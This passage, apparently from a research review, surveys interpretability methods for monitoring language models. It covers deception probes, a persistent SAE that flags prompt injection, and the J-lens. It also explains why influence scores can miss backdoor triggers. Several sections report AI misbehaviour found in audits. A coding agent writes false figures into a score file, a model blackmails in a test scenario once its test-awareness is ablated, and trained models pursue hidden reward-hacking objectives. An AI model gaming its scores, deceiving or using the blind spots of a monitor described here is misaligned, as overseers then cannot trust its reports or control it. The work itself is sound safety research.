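Deception probes can raise false alarms as well as miss lies. The main objection to watching signs is that a probe may respond as readily to text about deception, or to something else that often accompanies it, as to deception itself. Gupta and colleagues tested the 2025 probes on responses that contained falsehoods or deceptive lines but deceived nobody. Both probes raised false alarms on 87–100% of responses when the model was being sarcastic, playing a game of "wrong answers only" or reciting a liar's line as an actor in rehearsal. The rate stayed below 36% when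 the model translated or paraphrased a liar's line. A probe that responded only to the topic should have fired on the translations too, so these probes probably track something closer to role-play or the act of stating a falsehood.

In another control, described in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), experimenters told a model either to lie or to tell the truth, then inserted a response that stated no answer. The response could not contain a lie, yet the probes still separated the two instructions. A high score on such a task may therefore show only that a probe can detect which instruction the model received.

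von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, ran the most thorough of these tests. They had three models answer factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and in the role of someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The true answers came with one kind of prompt and the false answers with another, so a probe could score well just by recognising the prompt. To prevent this, they placed both answers after the same role-play prompt. They then built three further tests in which the false answer had a property that usually goes with truth: the model was more likely to produce it, it matched the belief of the character the model was playing, or it complied with an instruction. In the compliance test, for example, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the rule, and the wrong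 answer, "[11]", follows it.

The table gives AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B. A value below 0.5 means the probe tended to rate the false answers as more truthful.

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same role-play prompt | Likelihood test | Character's belief test | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest (2025) | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
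| Role-play with a reason to lie (2025) | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Facts, including instructed wrong answers | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. Its training data include questions where the prompt demands the wrong answer, so truth no longer correlates with compliance or likelihood. They designed the data to remove these shortcuts, so the perfect scores on the right aren't surprising. The 0.98 with a shared role-play prompt is better evidence, because the training data contained no role-play characters. Other shortcuts probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three special tests but only 0.17 with the shared prompt.

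Filtering features by their present influence would be a poor way to reduce these false alarms, because instructions to be sarcastic, play a role or summarise a phishing message all have a large effect on what the model writes. Von Klinski and colleagues achieved their improvement by changing the training examples, without measuring influence.

What counts as a false alarm also depends on the monitor's purpose. Gupta and colleagues label a falsehood spoken in the role of a medieval peasant as honest, because the model isn't trying to mislead anyone. But von Klinski and colleagues label one spoken in the role of a medieval physician as a lie, because the user still reads wrong information, so no probe could match both ways of labeling. Smith and colleagues consider this kind of ambiguity the main obstacle to progress, because without examples they can confidently call strategic deception,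 researchers can't properly measure how reliable any sign of it is.

### This token and later tokens

A feature that leaves the next token unchanged can still change a later one through attention. Suppose an AI agent reads an email containing a planted instruction to transfer money, summarises the email, checks a calendar and makes the transfer 300 tokens later. To look for delayed effects, one could remove a feature at position $t$ only, keep the text the same, and compare the output distributions $k$ positions further on:

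$$I_k = D\left(P_{t+k}\,\|\,Q_{t+k}\right)$$

A feature's current influence is $I_0$. In an agent that acts over hundreds of tokens, a near-zero $I_0$ is a weak reason to ignore the feature. A near-zero $I_k$ for every $k$ up to the end of the task would be a much better reason, although the denial about the user's gender shows that even such a feature might help detect a lie.

Monitoring over such distances requires a signal that stays readable. Ordinary SAEs treat each token separately. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the information behind a feature often outlasts the token on which it fires, and that the duration varies widely between features. Their persistent SAE therefore gives each feature a running state $s_t$, which moves part of the way towards the feature's current activity at every token:

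$$s_t = s_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\,(f_t - s_{t-1})$$

Here $f_t$ is how strongly the feature fires on token $t$, and $\lambda$ sets how much of the previous state carries over. The SAE learns a separate $\lambda$ for each feature. With $\lambda = 0.9$, a state with no new input loses half its strength in about 7 tokens. With $\lambda = 0.999$, the highest value allowed, it still has 70% after 350 tokens. Most features were fast and responded to details such as particular words or letters. The slowest 1% tended to follow the subject of the text.

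Luo and colleagues tested the method on records of an agent, built on Llama-3.3-70B, that had read text with or without a planted instruction. They used only attacks that had failed, so that a monitor couldn't succeed by spotting the harmful action. They ran each record through a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, and trained a linear probe to recognise an attack from this model's activations at the end of the untrusted text. They applied the same probe up to 350 tokens later. Fast features and ordinary SAEs gave the strongest signal at the start but fell towards chance with distance, while the slow features kept a clearer signal.

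Some of this advantage comes from the running state, which gives the slow features a memory that the ordinary SAEs lack. A simpler monitor could store the alarm triggered when a fast feature fired on the planted text. Luo and colleagues suggest that the slow features also fire again because the model's own activations still reflect the earlier text, and that this adds to the advantage.

The two sides would judge alarms on the failed attacks differently because they disagree about what a monitor is for. If its only purpose is to catch harmful actions, all of these alarms are false, because the agent never completed the attacker's task. An operator who wants to know about attempted attacks would count the same alarms as correct.

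The experiment can't show whether the signal would have influenced the agent later. Steering with the slow features shifted the smaller model's answer when Luo and colleagues asked it whether an attack had occurred, but that is an effect on the monitor's judgement. To measure $I_k$ for the agent, they would have had to remove the features from the agent's own activations at the planted text and see whether its later actions changed.

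## The case for weighting by what a feature could make the model say

A monitor that weights features by their potential influence can keep some that don't affect the present output, without having to keep every reliable sign of danger. For example, Cooney and colleagues' model has a hidden assumption about the user's gender. The feature for that assumption presumably has little effect while the model denies knowing the user's gender, but it would keep its weight because it affects French translations.

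The J-lens estimates something close to potential influence. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, to find the concepts that a model is in a position to put into words. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, describes these as "what it could talk about, if asked". The lens supplies the number that a rule for choosing features would need, though Gurnee and colleagues don't propose it as such a rule.

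### From a small change to a list of words

Take the residual stream $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$, and add a small vector $\delta$ to it. The remaining layers carry the change up to the final layer, both at the same position and, through attention, at later ones. If $\delta$ is small enough, the shift at position $t'$ is close to linear:

$$\Delta h_{\text{final},t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\;\delta$$

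The fraction is a matrix called the Jacobian. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which coordinate $i$ of the final vector changes with coordinate $j$ of the earlier one.

A Jacobian from a single prompt partly reflects what the model happens to be doing with a concept in that prompt. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average over prompts, over positions $t$, and over all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards:

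$$J_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p}\sum_{t}\sum_{t'\ge t} G^{(p)}_{t\to t'}$$

Here $G^{(p)}_{t\to t'}$ is the Jacobian from position $t$ to position $t'$ on prompt $p$, and $N$ is the number of terms in the sum.

The team used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text that resembles pretraining data. Each sequence has 8,256 pairs of positions with $t' \ge t$, and only 128 of those pair a position with itself, so nearly all the pairs in the average involve a later token. The 128 same-position pairs affect the average more than their number suggests, because the residual stream passes a change directly to the final layer at the same position. The result is one matrix per layer, which a developer computes once. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model in most of the experiments, the team stopped at the second-to-last layer because the last layer sometimes added noise.

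To read an activation, the lens multiplies it by this matrix and then applies the model's own normalisation and unembedding:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\, h_\ell)\big)$$

The highest-scoring tokens are the words that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce, now or later. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens, which assumes that a direction means the same thing in a middle layer as in the final layer.

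The same calculation gives a weight to a single feature. Write $v_w$ for the row of $W_U J_\ell$ that belongs to token $w$, known as the token's J-lens vector. Apart from the normalisation, feature $i$ contributes

$$f_i\,(d_i \cdot v_w)$$

to the score of $w$. Gradient times activation has the same form, except that it uses the gradient of the token's logit on the present input where this formula has $v_w$. In this linear approximation, then, current and potential influence differ only in whether one takes the slope on this input or the average slope over many texts and later positions.

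### Why the average matters

Suppose a feature raises the logit of "lightning" with a slope of 5 in 2% of contexts and has no effect on it in the rest. Its current influence on that word is zero on most inputs, but its potential influence, measured by its average slope across contexts, is 0.1 whatever the input. A feature with a slope of 5 in the present text and in almost no other has a large current influence but a potential influence close to zero. Averaging therefore favours features that affect the output in many different texts. Its drawback is that opposite effects cancel, so a feature that raises a word's logit in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half gets no weight for that word.

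Anthropic invited outside researchers to respond to the work. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) treat the averaging as the core of the method, because it separates what a model is ready to report from what happens to appear in its output in one context. In the same collection, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, gives the example of the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". By the token "Jordan", the model has already retrieved "basketball" and "Chicago", although neither word is likely to come next. Later positions can then use whatever they need from this stored information. Nanda attributes most of the J-lens's measured advantage over the logit lens to the later tokens in the average, since versions restricted to the current position did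 only slightly better than the logit lens.

A comparison with a third method, the tuned lens, also supports averaging. The tuned lens fits a linear map at each layer to match the model's actual output. It predicted the next token better than the other two lenses at every layer, and the J-lens predicted it worst through most of the network. But Gurnee and colleagues also built six sets of prompts on which the model has to work out an intermediate concept that appears in neither the question nor the answer, such as "Mars" on the way to "red". The J-lens listed these concepts more reliably than the other lenses on all six sets, while the tuned lens tended to skip to the answer. On the multi-step questions, ablating the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept also changed the output about twice as much as ablating the direction from either of the other lenses.

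So an average over unrelated texts was better at finding the concepts the model was using at that moment than a method fitted to the model's output. This result should also matter to people who favour weighting features by current influence. But every prompt required an intermediate concept, so the comparison doesn't show how often the lens lists concepts the model isn't using.

### One concept, several questions

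If potential and current influence differ, some concepts should have no effect on the output until a question calls for them. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that they might have implanted a thought in its activations, and asked it to report what it detected. While the model processed this request, they added the J-lens vector for a word such as "lightning" to its activations. In most trials the model named the implanted word, but only at the point in its reply where it had to identify the thought. In terms of the delayed effects $I_k$, the influence stayed near zero over the opening of the reply and then became large at one position.

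The injected vector was built to promote the word, so when the word appeared is more interesting than the fact that it did. To check that the J-lens had found something the model uses anyway, the researchers also built concept vectors without the lens. They recorded the activation that followed the request "Tell me about" a concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a part that a sum of 16 J-lens vectors could reproduce, which held only 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. In one test, the model thinks of an item in a category and then names it. Swapping the first part for another item's put the new item among the five most likely answers on 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder, scaled to the same size, did so on 5%. A probe trained on such activations could easily draw on the remainder, and would then read the concept accurately from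 a component that hardly affects what the model reports.

The clearest demonstration uses a Spanish passage and four tasks that depend on its language. The team replaced the J-lens component for "Spanish" with the one for "French" and changed nothing else.

| Task | Output before the swap | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
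| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Yes (correct) | Yes (correct) |

The team repeated this with eight passages. The name of the language appeared in the lens at similar rates in all the tasks. Answers that named the language or reasoned from it followed the swap on essentially every trial, while the other two kinds of answer hardly changed. So one direction, active on one passage, can have an effect on the output that ranges from almost nothing to decisive, depending on the question. A monitor that ranked it by current influence would drop it whenever the user asked for a continuation. (The model must have some other representation of the language, since it went on writing Spanish.)

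The same split appears in attention heads, the units that copy information between positions. Gurnee and colleagues scored the heads in the middle layers on how strongly and how faithfully they copy J-lens directions, and called the top 1% "broadcast heads". Ablating these heads changed the model's top next token at only 5% of positions in ordinary text, compared with 2% for an equal number of random heads from the same layers. But it cut the rate at which the model reported an injected concept from 0.54 to 0.09, while ablating random heads didn't reduce it. Heads aren't features, and reporting an injected concept is an odd task, but judging these heads by the next token alone would have badly underestimated their importance.

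In a broader test, the team ablated the concepts themselves, removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position except those for words the model was about to say. Accuracy on multi-step questions fell to near zero under the heaviest version, while performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and grammar judgements barely changed. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer at once, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

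But a J-lens vector's label can mislead about its role. In one experiment, a model read a sentence about croissants and the Louvre, which implied France, and was asked either to name the country or to name a different one. Ablating the "France" vector in the earlier middle layers left the model able to name France, but made it about five times as likely to name France when asked for a different country. In those layers, the vector that on average promotes the word was helping to keep it out of the answer. So an auditor who finds "deceive" in a readout can't tell from the word alone whether the model is moving towards deception or away from it.

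### Audits of models with planted objectives

The strongest argument for the J-lens as a safety tool comes from models that other researchers deliberately gave bad objectives. One model had learned that the reward models used in its training favour certain quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, and that it should satisfy these biases without telling the user. Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens at the start of its responses to neutral prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?", prompts that invited a quirk, and prompts that asked the model about itself. "Reward" and "bias" consistently appeared among the top 25 words for all three. They never appeared in a baseline model without the objective, and the logit lens did not show either word in the trained model.

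The words "reward" and "bias" almost certainly didn't affect the answer to the multiplication question, though the team didn't ablate them to check. A monitor limited to features that affect the current output would probably have ignored them. But the researchers already knew to count those two words. An auditor who didn't would have seen them in a list made up mostly of words like "assistant", "chat" and "bot". Nanda is still very impressed, because finding this objective had taken many researchers some time. He cautions, however, that narrow training can make a model represent its training topic constantly, so an objective that arose during normal training might not show up as easily.

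The second model had learned to cheat on coding tasks, and the cheating had generalised to wider misbehaviour. The team tested four versions, each built on the one before: a baseline, one trained further on synthetic documents that describe coding cheats, one trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and one given safety training. They gave each version 40 ordinary coding prompts, half asking for a function for the user's own system and half for code that would pass a given test. They then counted how often words such as "fake", "trick", "fraud" and "secretly" reached the top ten.

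The signal was clearest when the team forced the reply to begin with "I". At that token, the baseline showed essentially none of these words and the other three versions showed many, even when the request was as harmless as writing a credit-card number checker. Reinforcement learning strengthened the signal, and safety training weakened it without removing it. No version showed any signal on prompts unrelated to code. This is consistent with the final version's behaviour, since it still misbehaved mainly in coding tasks after safety training, but an auditor who tested only ordinary conversation would have found no signal. The lens's map is averaged over contexts, but the lens detects only concepts that are active on the current input.

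The words were already present in the version trained only on the documents. This could be an early warning, like the rise of the toxic persona feature before any misaligned answers, or it could equally reflect the documents' subject, which was cheating. Training a model on documents that describe the same cheats but condemn them would help separate the two explanations. Nanda isn't particularly impressed by this result because he suspects that such broad misalignment has a prominent linear direction that many methods could find.

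The team also read transcripts from production models without planted objectives. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 was searching for recent interpretability research when an auditor returned invented results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model's answer didn't mention these results. When applied to their text, the lens listed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model had classified them as an attack. Nanda writes that he wouldn't have thought of this explanation on first reading the transcript. In another transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance but edited the file of scores instead. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model wrote the false figures.

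These cases are hand-picked, and the paper doesn't report how often the same words appear during honest work. Weighting by potential influence wouldn't remove the false alarm on the phishing email, for example. An assistant that only reports the meeting's time could still say "fraud" if the user asked about the message, so a good J-lens should list the word. Like watching every reliable sign, this approach can raise false alarms because of a text's subject.

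One test included ordinary use. To measure whether the model had recognised that it was in a test, the team scored each activation by how much higher the lens ranked "fictional" and "simulation" than 100 unrelated words. They compared this score with another method, which translates activations into written descriptions and had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions. The score separated those 198 from a sample of 594 others with an AUROC of 0.85. Because the true labels are unknown, this figure measures only how well two imperfect tools agree. Average scores were higher in 12 of the 16 evaluations than in Anthropic's internal coding sessions, but higher in only ten than in its internal chats, so a threshold on this score would mistake a good deal of real use for testing.

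Recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs of a scenario that gave it the motive and the means. With the J-lens directions for words such as "fake" and "scenario" ablated, it attempted blackmail in 13 runs (7%), and the share of runs in which it wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%. Nanda finds this less convincing than the readouts, because the ablation may just have stopped the model from writing the words, and a model that hasn't written "this is a test" will reason differently afterwards. If so, the directions still influenced the behaviour, but through the written reasoning, where a reader could also have seen that the model recognised the test.

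### Weighting a whole dictionary

A developer with an SAE could use the lens to decide which SAE features deserve attention. Multiplying a feature's direction by $W_U J_\ell$ gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. For some features, a few related words score far above the rest. Gurnee and colleagues measure this with kurtosis, a statistic that is high for sharply peaked distributions. A feature for numerical limits had a kurtosis of 20.9, higher than 99.9% of features, and its top words were "limit" in several forms and languages. A feature for the loop variable in a countdown had a kurtosis of 0.3, and its top words were unrelated to loops. After they excluded features that mostly promote the next token, at most about 15% of the SAE's features passed their threshold.

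Unlike ablation and gradient times activation, this weight doesn't depend on whether the feature is firing, because $d_i \cdot v_w$ contains no $f_i$. It can therefore rank a feature highly even if it is inactive on every prompt the developer has tried. Fifteen per cent of a million features is far too many to inspect, but a developer could search the list for features whose top words include "secret" or "fake".

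Such a search can find features that an auditor would miss by reading only the texts that activate them. One feature fired most strongly on technical prose about subjects such as neutron capture and the Hubble constant, so an auditor might well have labelled it "scientific writing". But its top words through the lens were "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". Gurnee and colleagues concluded that it fires on text the model has classified as fabricated, which would include hoax science papers and the blackmail scenario. Suppressing the feature reduced the number of runs in which the model called that scenario a test from 28 to 10 out of 50.

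### What the lens leaves out

Some features that change the output get almost no weight. When a language model continues a text with lines of fixed width, it has to track the number of characters in the current line. Gurnee and colleagues found no numbers in the lens while the model did this, and swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When they asked the model for the length of a line, numbers appeared at twenty positions, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model evidently has the count in both cases, but the count is in a form the lens can detect only when the model is asked for it.

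They take this as a warning that a model that had practised a bad behaviour often enough might carry it out as automatically as it breaks lines, without the relevant concepts ever appearing in the lens. Nobody has shown this happening, but reinforcement learning repeats successful behaviour many times, which one would expect to make it automatic. The older criterion, ranking features by current influence, has a clear advantage here because it would still catch the feature behind such behaviour at the moment it acted.

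The J-space is the set of activations that can be built by adding together a small number of J-lens vectors, typically no more than 25. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations. This small component accounted for most of the effect in the reporting experiments, but reading it alone leaves most of the model's computation unexamined. In roughly the first third of the layers, the J-lens lists make little sense. Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether the model has nothing there that it could put into words or the average Jacobian is too crude to find it.

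The lens also reads out only single tokens. "Blackmail" is more than one token, so the lens lists only "black", and the reader has to guess the rest. An extension called the template lens handles longer words. For each word on a list of about 12,700, Claude wrote passages that lead up to it, and the team computed a direction from the model's average activation just before the word would appear. The template lens recovers "blackmail" whole, but someone has to choose the vocabulary in advance, and each word needs a few hundred runs of the model.

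A list of words can also be too vague to answer an auditor's question. The team had an automated auditor check 18 claims about what had happened inside the model across six transcripts. On four transcripts, the auditor did about as well with the J-lens as with the method that writes descriptions of activations. That method's findings also served as the answer key. On a transcript about reward hacking, the auditor scored 4.5 out of 10 with the J-lens and 10.0 with the other method. The lens had listed "reward" and "rejection", which the auditor reasonably called weak evidence.

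### Rare triggers and an average over ordinary text

An average over ordinary text is a poor guide to what happens under a rare trigger. Let $p$ be the share of contexts that contain the trigger, $a$ the average gradient of a token's logit in contexts without it, and $b$ the average in contexts with it. Then

$$v_w = (1-p)\,a + p\,b$$

The lens's sample contains 128,000 tokens, so a trigger that occurs once in a million tokens has about a 12% chance of appearing in it. If the trigger appears in one of the 1,000 sequences, that sequence has a weight of 0.001, so a slope of 5 adds at most 0.005 to the average. An attacker may choose a trigger that never occurs in ordinary text, in which case $p$ is zero and the lens contains no information about $b$. Two variants that Gurnee and colleagues considered would make this worse. Taking the median over prompts instead of the mean nearly erases any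 effect confined to a few prompts, and filtering out prompts with unusually large Jacobians could remove the one that contains the trigger.

The lens can still detect backdoors, because it applies the map derived from ordinary text to whatever activation the model has now. If a trigger leads the model to represent "secretly" in the usual direction, the word should appear in the readout as soon as the trigger does. But the average gives almost no weight to features that have an effect only under the trigger, such as a gate that does nothing until a second feature is active. A developer who chose a watch list by potential influence would leave such a feature out for much the same reason as one who used current influence.

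No sequence in the corpus is longer than 128 tokens, so the average also misses effects that take longer to appear, such as the email agent's transfer of money after 300 tokens. The lens produced sensible lists on much longer transcripts, which suggests that its directions remain valid over longer distances, but the weights come only from short texts.

A developer could add agent transcripts and attempted attacks to the corpus, but this helps only with triggers that somebody has thought of. Replacing the mean with the largest slope found anywhere would preserve rare effects, but nearly every feature would probably have a large slope somewhere among thousands of position pairs per prompt and a whole vocabulary of tokens, so the ranking would no longer exclude anything. Gurnee and colleagues tried restricting the kind of text in the corpus and saw no meaningful improvement, but they scored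 the result on ordinary intermediate concepts, which wouldn't show a gain on rare triggers.

### Nanda's verdict and replication

Nanda accepts the scientific claim that models keep intermediate results in something like a working memory and that the J-lens gives partial access to it. He is only somewhat persuaded that the lens is useful in practice. He expects it to suggest hypotheses an auditor would otherwise overlook, but also to produce many false positives and miss important things, and he wouldn't be surprised if it failed to help in any given investigation. He adds that hardly any interpretability method does better, and he thinks this one is worth building for Gemini. These judgments apply to an auditor who can follow up leads. Using the lens as an alarm that has to be right on its own is much harder, and Nanda wants more data on the false-positive rate before anyone relies on it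 even to confirm a hypothesis.

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia also repeated part of the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, using 25 prompts instead of 1,000. The tests on multilingual prompts and misspelled words replicated. Swapping a concept to change the model's report had a weak but positive effect. The tests on rhyme planning and arithmetic failed, which Nanda thinks could be due to mistakes in the replication or to the weaker model. On multi-step factual questions, swapping the intermediate concept worked, but swapping the final answer always worked better. He thinks this is because the questions were too easy and because pairs such as "France" and "Paris" have related directions, so swapping one partly swaps the other. In Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect at earlier layers than the answer swap, which is hard to explain that way.

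The replication also found something new in Qwen, whose vocabulary includes single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean". The lens listed these tokens after ambiguous text, including crossword clues, puns and lines of verse. Steering against them made the model less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme, although steering that hard can also damage a model in other ways. Ablating the same directions had little effect, so a monitor that scored them by ablation would have ranked them near the bottom of its list.

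## What a low influence score can mean

Every influence score comes from one kind of intervention on one set of inputs, which is why steering and ablation could give different results for the same directions in Qwen. A score near zero may mean that the feature cannot affect the output at all, that it needs a trigger the test inputs lack, that another feature is doing the same job, or that the output is already as high as it can go. A developer who drops every low-scoring feature from a watch list treats these cases as the same. High scores can mislead too, because an intervention may push a model into a state that it never reaches by itself.

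### Disconnected and dormant directions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, define two kinds of direction that look alike in tests on ordinary inputs. Their definitions use activation patching, which is what Huang and Chang did when they copied vectors from one run of their vision model into another. Let $U$ be one or more directions at some point in the model, and write $M_{U\leftarrow u}(x)$ for the output on input $x$ when the part of the activation along $U$ takes the value $u$. Then $U$ is causally disconnected if

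$$M_{U\leftarrow u'}(x) = M(x)\quad\text{for every value } u'$$

A feature is dormant if nearly all the values it takes on inputs of the same kind hardly change the output, but some other value would change the output substantially.

Their smallest example is a network that takes a number $x$, computes three hidden values and adds them up with fixed weights:

$$h = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

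The first hidden value is causally disconnected because its weight is zero. The second is dormant because it is always zero, but setting it to 1 would raise the output by 2. The third affects the current output. Ablating either of the first two does not change the output, and gradient times activation is zero for both, so a ranking by current influence ties them for last.

The first two values are very different for a monitor. A probe can read $x$ perfectly from the first, which will never affect the output. The second contains no information on any input so far, but if something activates it, it will have twice the effect of the third. The raw gradient is 0 for the first and 2 for the second, so it separates them here. This works because the network is linear, so its gradient is the same everywhere.

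Disconnected directions are easy to find inside an MLP. In GPT-2 small, each MLP computes 3,072 hidden values and then multiplies them by a matrix to produce only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer can't affect anything. But Makelov and colleagues found no direction in the residual stream after layer 8 that is disconnected from every later component. Monitors usually read the residual stream, so a score near zero there rarely means that a feature couldn't affect the output. More often, the model just isn't using the feature on the inputs tested.

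### No effect on which inputs?

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give a definition that makes the dependence on inputs explicit. Let $\psi$ stand for everything the model computes after a given layer, and let $X$ be a set of activations at that layer. The behavioural null space relative to $X$ is

$$\mathcal{N}(\psi, X) = \{\,v : \psi(x+v)=\psi(x)\ \text{for all } x\in X\,\}$$

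Adding a vector from the null space to any activation in $X$ leaves the output unchanged. Ablating feature $i$ means adding $-f_i d_i$, so if that vector lies in the null space, the feature's measured influence is zero on all of $X$. Each activation added to $X$ imposes another condition, which can shrink the null space but never expand it, so a feature that scores zero on ten thousand prompts may still affect the output on the next one.

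Grant and colleagues call a vector a dormant behavioural change if it has no effect in any context from a set $\mathcal{C}_1$ but does have an effect somewhere in a larger set $\mathcal{C}$. In symbols, these vectors form the set

$$\mathcal{N}(\psi, X, \mathcal{C}_1)\setminus\mathcal{N}(\psi, X, \mathcal{C})$$

where the backslash means "in the first set but not in the second". A backdoor fits this description if the developer's prompts make up $\mathcal{C}_1$ and the trigger occurs only in the rest of $\mathcal{C}$.

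Grant and colleagues also construct a small network that classifies inputs as A, B or C, and edit its activations to make it output A. The edit works while a context value stays below 0.75. Above 0.75, the network outputs C, even though the context value alone couldn't produce C at any value below 1. A researcher who tested only low context values would see nothing wrong. Finding every such change would require testing all possible contexts, which they consider infeasible.

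A single formula is enough to show how a feature can score zero and still matter. Suppose the logit of some token rises by

$$10\cdot\text{ReLU}(f+t-1.5)$$

where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The feature $f$ is firing at strength 1, and $t$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't.

| | Logit gain with $f = 1$ | Logit gain with $f$ ablated | Effect of ablation |
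|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger ($t=0$) | $10\cdot\text{ReLU}(-0.5) = 0$ | $10\cdot\text{ReLU}(-1.5) = 0$ | None |
| Trigger ($t=1$) | $10\cdot\text{ReLU}(0.5) = 5$ | $10\cdot\text{ReLU}(-0.5) = 0$ | 5 logits lost |

Without the trigger, the gradient is also zero, because a small change in $f$ can't bring the sum above zero. When the trigger is present, the five extra logits multiply the token's odds by about 148, which would raise a probability of 0.1% to roughly 13%. Gradient times activation would then give 10, twice the true effect, because the ReLU's output reaches zero when $f$ has fallen only halfway to zero.

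The feature $f$ has no measurable influence on ordinary inputs, but the triggered behaviour can't happen without it, so a feature with no measurable effect isn't necessarily harmless. The example leaves open whether a monitor should watch $f$. Because $f$ fires at the same strength whether or not the trigger is present, an alarm based on $f$ alone would go off on many harmless inputs. The monitor would do better to track the combination of $f$ and $t$, or whatever later feature that combination activates.

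Steering can expose this gate, since doubling $f$ to 2 without the trigger gives the same 5 logits as adding the trigger. But if the gain were $5\cdot f\cdot t$ instead, no value of $f$ would have any effect when $t=0$, and a researcher limited to trigger-free inputs couldn't tell the feature from a causally disconnected one. Language models contain many such products. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) examined Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models in which each MLP neuron multiplies two numbers, one of which acts as a gate.

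A feature can also have a gradient score of zero because its effect is saturated, meaning that a stronger activation would not increase it. If a feature contributes $5\cdot\min(f,1)$ logits and its activation $f$ is 3, a small change in $f$ does nothing, so the gradient is zero. Ablating the feature would still remove all 5 logits.

The softmax also saturates, and ablation doesn't solve this problem if the researcher measures its effect by KL divergence. Suppose a feature adds 3 logits to one of two candidate tokens. If the model gives that token a probability of 99.99%, removing the feature lowers the probability only to 99.8%, and the KL divergence is about 0.0016 nats. If the probability starts at 90%, the same removal lowers it to 31%, and the divergence is 0.77 nats. The logit gap falls by 3 in both cases. Ranking features by KL divergence therefore tends to undervalue those behind a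 model's most confident outputs, for which the logit gap is a safer measure.

### Features that can stand in for each other

Now suppose the gain is $5\cdot\max(f,g)$, with $f$ and $g$ both equal to 1. Removing either feature alone leaves the gain at 5, but removing both reduces it to 0. Each feature therefore scores zero in a test that ablates one at a time, and a monitor that relied on these scores would drop both, although together they account for the entire effect. If $f$ were 1.01 instead, gradient times activation would assign the whole gain of 5.05 to $f$ and none to $g$, although ablating $f$ would reduce the gain by only 0.05 logits.

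Philosophers call this problem overdetermination. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) gives an example in which Jane and Julie both poison Bob. The "but-for" test counts something as a cause only if the result wouldn't have happened without it, so by this test neither of them killed him. Single ablation is a but-for test. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) argues that interpretability research has adopted this theory of causation, with its known faults, and so will systematically miss causes when each is sufficient on its own.

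Experimental evidence for such redundancy goes back at least to *The Hydra Effect* (2023), which reported that when researchers ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. The models were trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network and might have explained the result.

The best-documented case is in GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model has to predict "Mary". Three attention heads are mainly responsible for copying the name, and earlier research had identified eight others as backups. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that ablating the three main heads lowers the logit gap between the two names by only 0.28, from 2.57, while the backups' direct contribution roughly triples, from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating all eleven heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the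 sum of the separate effects. To check that the backups were compensating for the main heads, they removed the main heads but held the backups at their normal outputs, which lowered the gap by another 0.57 logits.

Gong and colleagues also prove that closer study of the intact model can't always distinguish a backup feature from an irrelevant one. Take $5\cdot\max(f,g)$ again, but with $f=2$ and $g=1$, and add a third feature $n=1$ that the formula ignores. The backup $g$ and the irrelevant $n$ have the same activation, the same gradient (zero) and the same ablation effect (zero), so no score based on those three numbers can separate them. After somebody removes $f$, ablating $g$ lowers the output by 5 logits, while ablating $n$ still has no effect.

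The examples so far produce low scores in different ways, and a developer would need different tests to find the effect.

| Example | Effect of ablation | Gradient times activation | What would reveal an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnected: $h_1$ in the three-unit network | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
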